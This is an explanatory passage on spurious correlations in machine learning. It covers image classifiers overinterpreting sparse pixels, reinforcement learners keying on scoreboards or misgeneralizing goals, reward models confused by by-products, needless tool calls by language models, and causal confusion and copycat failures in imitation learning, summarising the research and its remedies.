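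It is harder to say whether the patterns hold outside the benchmark. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of 2,000 similar pictures on which most networks score lower. ResNet18 scored 88.9% on whole pictures from this set and 89.4% on the chosen 5% of pixels. Because the program chose new pixels for each picture to preserve the network's answer, the two scores would be much the same whether or not the network was relying on something fragile. A better test would change the suspected pattern and keep the object, for example by photographing pandas without bamboo.

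Carter and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the sufficient subsets were smaller for pictures the networks got wrong than for those they got right. The networks were less confident about the pictures they got wrong, so one would expect them to need more pixels. The smaller subsets therefore suggested that sparse, meaningless patterns were causing some of the errors. But Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the opposite in 15 ImageNet networks, which needed about 2.6 percentage points more of the image when they misclassified it. They used a different search and required only that the top answer stay the same, so their result does not directly refute the earlier one, but it does show that a small subset is not a dependable warning of an error.

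Two changes to the networks made the subsets larger, which Carter and colleagues count as an improvement because people recognise larger subsets more often. The first was to average the outputs of several separately trained networks. Pixels that suffice for one network rarely suffice for another. A second ResNet18 correctly classified only about a quarter of the first one's subsets, so the average tends to need pixels that work for several networks at once. Averaging five ResNet18 networks also raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%.

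The second change, input dropout, blanks out a random fifth of the pixels in every picture, both in training and in use. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on normal pictures by one percentage point but raised its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ones from 75.1% to 80.4%. The accuracy gain is real, but the larger subsets are weaker evidence that the network uses more meaningful features, because dropout also makes masked pictures more like those the network was trained on, which could by itself change the size of the subsets.

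### Newer vision models

The networks in the main experiments were designs from the mid-2010s, and newer ones can need even less of the picture. The largest networks that Kelly and colleagues tested, some with over a billion parameters, needed about 5% of the image to keep their answer, while the older Inception networks needed about 24%. The researchers suspect overfitting, but a small subset can also mean that a network is robust to masking. This kind of search usually selects pixels that are on the object or overlap it, so a small subset may still be meaningful.

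Results also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (*What Pixels Are Enough?*, 2026) used blurred and distorted copies of the same picture instead of a flat colour, and required the visible region to preserve the network's output under cropping, rotation and colour changes. In several current networks, the regions that met this requirement were compact and recognisable. The networks can therefore work from recognisable regions, but they might also accept unrecognisable ones, because the test tends to exclude fragile scatterings of pixels.

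Better evidence that current models use patterns people cannot see comes from the faint traces that cameras and file formats leave in a picture. Ramos and colleagues examined 47 networks that turn pictures into numerical descriptions for other programs to use, and found that these traces affected which pictures the networks treated as similar. A network that was almost perfect at finding a second photograph of the same object could fall below 85% when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the original.

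In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested where this sensitivity comes from. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then varied how often its training pictures used that setting. The stronger the link, the more the compression affected the network's classifications. With strong links, accuracy fell on normal test pictures and rose on test pictures with the same link. Because the researchers controlled the signal, this evidence is more convincing than finding a sufficient subset. The natural link in ImageNet is much weaker than most of those they created, so the effect there should be smaller. Adding random blur, colour changes and greyscale pictures to training greatly reduced the sensitivity.

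*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that DINOv2 and DINOv3 produce grid patterns and smooth waves in their internal features when given random pixels. These two widely used families of networks are trained without labels, partly by predicting the content of hidden image patches, which seems to encourage them to fill in what is not there. The same features also interfere with the processing of real photographs, and damping them raised one DINOv3 model's success at locating objects from 27.0% to 58.7%. This finding is related to overinterpretation but is not an example of it, because it concerns internal features rather than confident decisions about a class.

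People can also misread what a model responds to. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) reports that in four of six vision models, "Human" labels for face-like objects persisted or became more common when the face-like arrangement was removed, so a model that gives this label may not be reacting to the face, even though it appears to be.

Models that answer written questions about pictures can be confident without any picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard tests, four such models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Much of the evidence the models use in these tests comes from the wording of the questions, not from meaningless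 pixels.

Training can reduce this behaviour. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that lowered the rate of such answers to blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, and eliminated them for blank images. The remaining failures involved real images of the right kind but not the ones the question was about, such as another patient's scan. The trained models also declined some questions about valid images.

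## Features that accompany reward without producing it

A controller trained by reward gets less guidance than an image classifier, which receives the correct label for every training picture. The controller receives only a score, often long after the choices that led to it, and the score doesn't show which part of the observation mattered. When a run goes better than usual, the training algorithm makes the actions in that run more likely in response to similar observations. It adjusts the response to the observation as a whole, so any input that varied with success can gain influence over the controller's actions.

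In a task that takes time, many features vary with success. A controller that does well gets further into the task, where the clock is later, the score is higher and the scenery is different. Any of these features shows how far the run has progressed, which is often enough to choose the next action if every run unfolds in much the same way.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first full account of this problem. It opens with Sonic the Hedgehog, a video game in which the character runs through a level from left to right. An agent rewarded for horizontal distance trained on 47 levels until it reached a reward of 5,000, then played 11 levels it had never seen.

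A heat map of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer and score in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. The background moves backwards as the character runs forwards, so it also tracks progress. Another agent, trained on the scoreboard alone, still reached 5,000 without seeing the character, the enemies or the ground. The game always responds the same way to the same button presses, so the agent could presumably learn what to press at each time shown on the timer.

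They also covered only the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was about 40, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gains are small compared with the drop from 5,000 in training to little more than 1,000 in the test. Those two figures are not strictly comparable, because the test started the agent at various points in each level, but most of the problem clearly remained. The clouds were still visible, and even an agent that ignores the scenery can fail on a new layout.

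### An observation in two parts

Song and colleagues call the problem observational overfitting, meaning a reinforcement learner's dependence on features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the task works. To separate it from other causes of failure, they kept the workings of a task fixed and changed only what the agent sees. Their model of an observation is

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

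where s is the true state of the game and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the part that means the same in every level, such as the character and the enemies. The function g_θ produces the decoration, which differs between levels, and h combines the two into one picture. Both parts depend on s. Within a single level, the decoration can therefore be as good a guide to the state as the character itself.

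The first test of the model used the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The controller's action is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the cost grows with the square of the error and the square of the effort spent correcting it. By default, the observation had 100 useful numbers and 1,000 decorative ones. With only one training level, infinitely many policies are equally good, because a policy can base any share of its action on the useful numbers and the rest on the decorative ones. Only the policy that relies entirely on the useful numbers is best across all levels.

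A one-dimensional case shows which of these policies training selects. Suppose the right action is k times the state s, and the cost is the squared difference between the action and ks. The observation contains s and n decorative copies of it. The controller multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

action = (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ) × s

Gradient descent repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the cost. All the inputs are equal in the training level, so it shifts all the weights by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, they stay equal, and they stop changing when they add up to k. Each weight is then k/(n + 1), and the controller makes no errors.

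Suppose a new level flips the sign of every copy, as if the scenery scrolled the other way. The real input now contributes ks/(n + 1) and the copies contribute −nks/(n + 1), so the action becomes

action = k × (1 − n)/(n + 1) × s

With one copy, the action is always zero. With nine copies it is −0.8ks, so the controller pushes in the wrong direction with 80% of the proper force.

Longer training in the same level would not help, because the cost is already zero. Starting from random weights would not help either, because equal shifts preserve the differences between the weights, so the decoration's initial weights still affect the finished policy. Song and colleagues prove more generally, for a regulator that acts only once, that gradient descent never changes the parts of the policy that the training levels do not exercise.

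Training on more levels helps. Their proof implies that, starting from zero, a controller trained on m levels with unrelated decorations gives the useful part m/(m + 1) of its proper weight, which is half with one level and ten elevenths with ten. Contrary examples also help, but they can work slowly. In the one-dimensional case with one copy, suppose the copy's sign is flipped in 1% of the training examples. Only the correct policy then has zero cost, so gradient descent will eventually reach it. But the controller learns to tell the two inputs apart 99 times more slowly than it learns to make their weights add up to k, so a short training run would end close to the faulty policy.

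In the experiments, larger networks were mostly less prone to memorising scenery, even though they have more room to do so. Adding linear layers to the regulator reduced the gap between training and test performance, although the extra layers cannot express any new policy. Song and colleagues also trained image-processing networks on the decoration alone, so that memorising each level was the only way to succeed. A network with 600,000 parameters could memorise 30 levels but not 50, while one with 823,000 could not memorise even two. The larger network also had a different design, which the researchers think made it favour simpler policies.

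### Which accompanying feature the agent follows

The model in the linear example relies equally on each feature, but real networks rely on some features more than others. In CoinRun, another running game, the agent has to reach a coin, which normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. Training had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but running to the right had always earned that reward.

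A little variety in training can break this association. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with the coin at random positions in the last fifth of the level and then collected coins placed anywhere.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which feature an agent pursues when several predict the reward perfectly. They trained agents to reach an object in a small maze, such as a red cross, so that colour and shape were equally good guides to the reward. They then offered each agent pairs of other objects and recorded which it reached first. Among the 12 agents trained on a single target, shape tended to matter more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least, though nothing in the reward favoured either.

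The order of training also mattered. Brown and Young trained 96 copies of these agents further on a second target, and the agents remained somewhat attracted to features of the first target even when those features were no longer part of the goal. If the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value it more and valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would. Training on a red cross and then a red ring can therefore produce a different agent than training on the same targets in reverse order. Someone who knows only the final task and how well the agent performs it cannot tell what the agent will pursue elsewhere.

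### Needless web searches

Language models that use tools can acquire the same kind of habit. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions using web search and a tool for running Python code. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Of the 1,000 training questions, half were factual questions, for which search is useful, and half were math problems, for which Python is useful.

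Every factual question received an added cue, while the mathematical questions stayed unchanged. Each of three training runs used a different cue: a label that looked like the source of a page in a web index, a tag containing the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between markers. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search.

To measure how the cue affected searching, the researchers asked the model each mathematics question twice, once with the cue and once without. Any difference in the number of searches must come from the cue or from random variation in the model's replies. They count a habit as spurious if the cue makes the model much more likely to use a tool on the same question and the tool does not improve the chance of a correct answer. The mathematics questions used in training came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level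 word problems.

| Cue on the factual training questions | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |

The largest rise was 39.2 percentage points. In models that had the same training without cues, adding a cue to the test question raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

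Checking only the final answers could easily miss pointless searches. On GSM8K, the model trained with the web-index label answered 83.0% of the questions correctly with the label and 84.4% without it, although it searched over 40 times as often with the label. The model can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still do the sum correctly. It then receives the full reward, so training does nothing to discourage the search. A drop in accuracy can also overstate the harm done by extra searches. With the answer-format instruction, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 11.8 points, from 93.4% to 81.6%, but the search rate rose by only 9.5 points. Even if every extra search had spoiled a correct answer, the instruction must also have lowered accuracy in some other way.

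Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse. They added code-related cues, such as the heading of a programming notebook, to the mathematical questions and then looked for needless use of Python on factual ones. They found very little. The notebook heading lowered the rate by 0.3 points, and a "code" tag raised it by 0.7. A line that normally opens a Python script raised it by 5.2 points, but the same line raised it by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues.

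The proposed explanation is that a cue becomes attached to a tool only when the model learns to use that tool well. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the mathematical ones stayed between 45% and 50%. This fits the linear example, in which an input gains weight only while training is still reducing the error.

The team swapped the cues to test whether a difference in their strength might explain the results instead. Search-related cues on the mathematical questions still produced no clear increase in Python use. Code-related cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model had learned that task. The cue's meaning therefore matters too. A web-index label presumably works better because the model already associates it with the web.

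The evidence for the role of competence is suggestive but limited. It comes from comparing one task the model learned with one it did not, and the two tasks differ in many other ways. Each result also comes from a single 30-step training run with one fairly small model.

The habit also depended on how reliably the cue accompanied factual questions. When all the training questions with the answer-format instruction were factual, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The rise was 11.7 points when 80% were factual, and it disappeared at 70%. Each level had one run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

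The remedy was to reward the decision to search as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. The increase in searches caused by the cues fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved. These problems never need a search, so it is unclear whether the penalty also discourages useful searches on factual questions. The method also requires a judge that can tell when a tool is necessary, and nobody can make that judgment for an unexplained signal such as the pump's voltage.

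### When the reward is itself learned

In all these experiments the reward was correct and the policy became attached to something else. For many tasks nobody can write down a correct reward, so engineers train a second model to supply it. People compare pairs of runs, and the reward model learns to give higher totals to the runs they prefer. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers run A to run B is

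P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two runs. Each comparison shows which run was better but not why, so the model can explain it by any feature on which the runs differ.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for cases where a reward model relies on a feature that doesn't determine the true reward but closely accompanies one that does in the data. In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water reliably indicates arrival. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, and an agent trained on that model can earn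 reward by standing still anywhere.

As with the pump's motor sensor, the association can fail without any outside change. It holds only for agents that walk to the goal, and training a new policy on the faulty reward produces one that doesn't. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this to be a general pattern. Optimising a faulty reward moved the policy into situations that were unlike the reward model's training data and had high predicted reward but low true reward.

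A reward model can rely on a feature that merely accompanies reward even when its training data is accurate. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models on the exact rewards from video games instead of human comparisons. In Seaquest, where the agent scores points by playing a submarine, the model relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment of reward. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the model tracked the ball instead, because the score display changes one step after the reward, too late to help predict it.

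They also trained a reward model on a small grid with one goal block, which the agent covers when it arrives. The model had apparently learned to give a reward whenever no goal block was visible. The researchers confirmed this with made-up images that had no goal block and showed the agent nowhere near a goal. The model still gave a reward close to 1.

A wrong reward model can still produce good behaviour. The same model trained a good policy in a new grid with two goals, although the rewards it gave were wrong. It still gave slightly more reward for reaching a goal than for being elsewhere, and a policy needs only such differences. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the model would fail if some object on the grid removed the goal blocks, because it would reward the agent for going to that object.

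When a by-product is easier to detect than the real cause, a model can get nearly every case wrong once the two no longer occur together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the cube-pulling task, the larger cube was always red during training. A model that saw camera images ranked every test pair correctly when the colours stayed the same. When they were swapped, it ranked only 5.3% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because it nearly always preferred the smaller cube, which was now red.

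Training one model on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised accuracy to 58.7%. Hwang and colleagues then added a short reason to each comparison, "the cube is larger", and made the model explain the preference using only the part of its internal description that matched the reason. This raised accuracy to 98.0%. The benefit was less consistent when the model received numerical measurements instead of images. For pulling, the model did slightly worse with reasons than without (86.0% against 90.7%). The reasons were all written by a program and were always correct, which people's reasons may not be.

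Chen and colleagues tried to choose better comparisons instead. Their method picks the run whose place in the ranking would be most informative, and it ranks all the runs it has chosen. In a version of the water task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. The standard method did well in some of its five runs and failed in others, depending on whether the reward model had learned the false goal. The researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

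### Breaking the correlation during training

Engineers can sometimes create the contrary examples that the training data lacks. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this, using as its main illustration a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. The confounders are the sun and human activity. A car that has learned to associate darkness with empty roads may fail on the night of a big concert.

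The method takes a recorded situation and replaces one variable, chosen at random, with its value from another record. It looks for a record that differs as much as possible in that variable and as little as possible in the others. For example, it might put night-time brightness into a scene of heavy daytime traffic. A second model then predicts what would happen next and what reward would follow. A penalty pushes this model to drop inputs it does not need. The controller trains on a mixture of real and altered records.

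Ding and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks in which they changed the correlation after training. They scaled the scores so that 1.00 is the result of the ordinary training method before the change. After the change, the ordinary method scored between 0.08 and 0.81, and their method scored between 0.61 and 1.04. Their method also lost little under the original conditions, scoring 0.92 or more. Methods that add random noise to the observations helped much less and sometimes did harm. Small random errors do not produce new combinations of features, such as a dark road full of cars. On a cube-lifting task, one of these methods scored 0.31 after the change, compared with 0.58 for ordinary training.

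The swaps can also break real connections. If wet roads lengthen braking distances, a record that combines a wet road with a short braking distance will train the controller on a false relationship. When more than 80% of the records were altered, performance fell sharply both before and after the change. The second model may also be unreliable, because it infers which variables matter from the same correlated data. If two variables always varied together in the records, it has no sound basis for choosing between them.

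Ding and colleagues tested the method only on tasks where a short list of numbers describes the situation, such as the driving tasks, which use 12 or 24. Brightness is a single entry in such a list, so a program can replace it, but in a camera image it affects every pixel. In the Sonic levels, someone had to notice the scoreboard before blacking it out.

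## Imitation learners that mistake an effect for a cause

An imitation learner has only the expert's log to learn from, so it can come to rely on anything in the log that correlates with the expert's actions, including the effects of those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls it causal confusion when a cloned policy fails because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions.

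### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary car whose neural network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. A second network of the same design learns from the same pictures with the dashboard covered. It learns to brake for pedestrians instead and drives well.

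A made-up example shows why the first network's training error stays low. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, the light lags the pedal by one picture, and the driver brakes once a minute for four seconds. The rule "brake if the light is on" then matches the driver in 598 of that minute's 600 pictures. It fails only in the pictures where the driver first presses or releases the pedal. Recordings held back from training would give the same result, since the same driver made them.

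Once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes. But the network brakes only if the light is already on, so a car that sets off with the light off will not stop for a pedestrian.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, arrows run from the previous moment (what was on the road and what the driver did) to everything in the current picture, including the pedestrian and the light. Another arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's next action, but none runs from the light to that action. The light and the action are still correlated because the previous moment influences both, which makes it a confounder. The driver's braking switched on the light, and the pedestrian who caused the braking is usually still in the road, so the driver brakes again. When the network drives, its own previous action determines whether the light is on, so the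 light no longer reliably indicates the right action, but the pedestrian still does.

More information can therefore make a policy worse. With the dashboard covered, the network can reduce its error only by using the road. Uncovering the dashboard gives it an easier way to reduce its error on the logged data, but this way fails when the network drives the car.

### Showing the previous action on the screen

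De Haan and colleagues recreated the brake light problem in five simple tasks. Two were simulations whose state is given by a few numbers: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Hopper, a one-legged robot. The others were the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One imitator saw the ordinary task, and another also saw the previous action, shown as an extra number in the simulations or as a digit on the game screen.

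Both imitators learned to predict the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted them better but scored −4.0 when it played, while the other scored 15.0. Given enough demonstrations, the ordinary imitators approached the expert's performance. Those that saw the previous action needed many more to catch up, or never did.

De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Dequan Wang and colleagues that found the same pattern in simulated driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only a little over half as far and had about twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the ratio is uncertain.

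### Choosing among the possible causes

Each feature of the observation either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, so n features allow 2ⁿ causal graphs. With 30 features, that is over a billion. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act under all of them. For each training example, the program tosses a coin for every feature, sets the losing features to zero and tells the network which ones it removed. If X is the list of features and G is a matching list of ones and zeros, the network computes

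action = f(X × G, G)

where × multiplies the lists entry by entry. After training, each choice of G gives a policy that uses only the features marked with a one.

Next, to find the best G, the program picks a G, plays a whole game with it and records the total reward. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from which features were switched on, and uses the features with high weights more often in later games.

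Suppose the car has only two features, the pedestrian and the light, and each policy makes ten drives. The policy that uses neither feature completes no drives safely. Using only the pedestrian gives nine safe drives, using only the light gives none, and using both gives two. On average, using the pedestrian adds 5.5 safe drives and using the light subtracts 3.5, so the program keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

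Alternatively, the program can collect the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, query the expert for an action in each, and keep the graph whose policy best matches the answers.

A standard statistical test on the log could not replace these steps. Such a test checks whether a feature still helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. If the previous state and action fully determine the pedestrian's position, the position adds nothing to the prediction, and the test would wrongly discard it.

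A game screen doesn't come with a list of features, so for the Atari games another network first compressed each picture to 30 numbers. This compression lowered the scores somewhat even without the misleading digit.

| Game | Ordinary screen | Ordinary screen, compressed | Previous action shown, compressed | Previous action shown, compressed, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | 12.3 | −4.0 | 11.6 |
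| Enduro | 39.5 | 36.7 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| UpNDown | 80.9 | 54.5 | 24.0 | 66.3 |

The remedy recovered nearly all of the loss in Pong, about half in Enduro and more than the full loss in UpNDown, measured against the compressed versions. These results are for the best models after 1,000 trial games. In Pong, the features it kept described the ball and paddles, and altering the features it rejected changed only the digit.

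On MountainCar and Hopper, the program found the correct causes within tens of trial runs. Asking the expert also helped on both tasks, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a widely used method in which the expert labels situations that the imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. But asking the expert did not work on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well. That leaves trial runs, which are harmless in Pong but could injure people if a real car tried out policies that ignore pedestrians.

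### Copying the previous action

An imitator can tell what the expert just did even without seeing a brake light, because two successive video frames can show whether the car is slowing. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe the "copycat problem", in which a policy infers the previous action from its recent observations and repeats it. They expect this when the expert's actions seldom change and the observations reveal those actions.

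Their example is a car waiting at a traffic light. In a ten-step version, the car is already braking before step 1, and the light is red for six steps and then turns green.

| | Steps 1–6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | red | green | green |
| Expert | brake | accelerate | accelerate |
| Copy of the expert's previous action | brake | brake | accelerate |
| Copy of its own previous action | brake | brake | brake |

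On the logged data, copying the previous action gives the right answer nine times out of ten. It is wrong only at step 7, because at step 8 the previous action in the log is the expert's "accelerate". When the copycat drives, it copies its own previous action instead. It brakes at step 7, so it brakes again at step 8 and never starts moving.

By comparison, a policy that relies on the light but detects green only 60% of the time matches the expert on an average of 8.4 of the ten steps, so it looks like the worse imitator. When driving the car, though, it would accelerate at least once during the first four green steps 97% of the time.

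Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' speeds, so a policy needed two successive observations to work out how the robot was moving. They then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was one eighth of the error for the expert. The clones whose actions had become most predictable tended to earn the least reward, and some clones controlling a running robot called HalfCheetah never made it move.

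Removing the history is a poor solution because the history also contains useful information. The HalfCheetah clone scored −38 with one observation and 820 with two, compared with 1,336 for the expert. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make this prediction difficult. The second network also receives the correct current action, so the policy can keep any information that the current and previous actions share. This information is useful because the correct action is usually the same as the previous one.

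This, together with a limit on how much information the features could carry, raised HalfCheetah's score to 1,250. Hopper's score rose from 293 to 1,086, while its expert scored 1,780. The score on a humanoid robot rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963. The method did not yet help significantly with camera images as input.

Driving tests that compare a predicted path with a recorded one can miss a planner that just continues its past motion, because the recorded motion also continues smoothly. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) cites a finding that a simple network using the car's own motion could beat much more elaborate systems. Zhou, Shi and Li therefore built a benchmark from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. It keeps one second of history fixed and gives the car several destinations, which may require it to turn, change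 lanes or go straight on, so continuing the past motion cannot be right for all of them.

In the closed-loop test, the simulator carries out each decision, and the planner makes the next one from wherever the car ends up. Zhou and colleagues report that adding reinforcement learning made their planner safer and more adaptable than imitation alone did.

### False causes in robot demonstrations

The people who collect demonstrations can also create false causes, even if the robot's actions don't affect the misleading signal. In *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a real robot arm has to take a book from a shelf. It should pull the book horizontally, or vertically if another book lies on top. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but horizontal pulls occurred more often in front of a white background and vertical pulls in front of another colour. In tests with a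 white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials.

Agia and colleagues estimated how giving each demonstration slightly more weight in training would change the robot's success rate. They recorded 25 runs and traced the robot's actions back to the demonstrations that had made them more likely. A demonstration counted as harmful if it mainly made actions in failed runs more likely. By this measure, horizontal pulls in front of white were harmful, and training on a better-balanced selection raised the success rate to 84%.

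A rise from 11 successes to 21 in 25 trials is unlikely to be chance. But all the tests used the white background, so they do not show how the new policy performs against the other colour. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to suspect the background in advance. A rival method, which learned to distinguish the situations in failed runs from those in successful ones, appeared to treat the stacked book as the cause of failure. The book was present when the robot failed, but the background caused the wrong movement.

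Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, can make similar mistakes despite their broad training. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on two groups of simulated tasks, one seen only from the left and the other only from the right. When they swapped the views, the model never completed the task it was instructed to do. The new camera angle had not simply disabled it, because it often carried out a task it had seen from that view in training, scoring 0.73 on a measure of this substitution.

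The remedy trains the model to predict the next few moments as a summary that stays the same when the view, lighting or background changes. The model bases its actions partly on that prediction. With swapped views, its success rate rose to 0.58 and the substitution score fell to 0.05. On a wider set of visual changes, it completed 69.1% of tasks, compared with 57.7% for the best alternative. That alternative did better on unaltered scenes, with 95.3% against 81.6%.

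A drop in performance after a visual change is weaker evidence that a learner relies on a false cause. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one gripper to the other, with six other cubes always in the same places. Removing the six cubes cut the success rate from 0.89 to 0.23. A version of de Haan and colleagues' remedy raised the rate without the cubes to 0.82. But cubes that never move cannot indicate what the expert will do next, so the network may have failed because it had never seen the table without them. Training with one to six extra cubes, in varied colours and positions, worked at least as well (0.91), though it required more varied demonstrations.

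Another way to identify causes is to record where the expert looks. For *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), people played 15 Atari games and drove a simulated car while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Training then penalised the network when the parts of the image that most activated it were different from the parts the person had looked at. The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

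Gaze training raised game scores by an average of 27.1% over plain cloning when the previous action was displayed on the screen, and by 13.0% on ordinary screens. But much of the damage from displaying the action could remain. In the game Qbert, it cut the plain clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised the score only to 5,840. In the driving simulator, gaze training improved the overall driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The method depends on experts looking at what matters, and it does not address the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of pictures.

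### Accumulated drift or a wrong cause

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the failures attributed to causal confusion come from drift rather than from confusion about causes. They agree that imitators come to rely on signals such as the previous action. But they blame the failures on a process in which small errors lead to situations that are rare or missing in the expert's log, where the imitator makes more errors, as with the slightly slow pump that nearly empties the tower.

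Suppose a policy makes T = 100 decisions per run and errs in a fraction ε = 0.001 of the situations the expert encounters. If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, we would expect Tε = 0.1 mistakes per run. If one mistake can spoil every later decision, the standard upper limit on the expected number is T²ε = 10, a hundred times as many.

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal account because the picture shows both the pedestrian and the brake light. Among pictures with the same pedestrian, the expert's braking does not depend on the light. In symbols, P(action | do(picture)) = P(action | picture), where "do" means that somebody sets the contents of the picture from outside. Enough recordings of every combination would therefore lead a sufficiently flexible network to the expert's rule. At the traffic light, for example, a policy that accelerates on green gets all ten steps right, so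 it fits even the log better than copying does. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to limited data or to networks that cannot represent the expert's rule.

They also found that plain cloning works well on common benchmarks. With 25 expert runs, it scored 3,258 on Hopper, close to the expert's 3,554. They repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. This doesn't refute the copycat results, because Wen and colleagues had hidden the robots' speeds, which makes the expert's rule harder to recover.

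If drift is the problem, the imitator needs training in the situations it reaches. DAgger provides this by having the expert show what to do in them. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find out which situations the imitator reaches, then giving more weight to existing recordings of the expert in similar ones. Their method works only if the expert visited those situations at least occasionally.

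Both sides agree that a hidden cause would be a genuine causal problem. Suppose the driver brakes for a siren that the camera cannot record. The brake light is then the log's best sign of the siren, and the network would learn to rely on it even with unlimited recordings. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from airline pricing. Holidays raise both fares and ticket sales, so a program without data on holidays may wrongly predict that raising fares increases sales.

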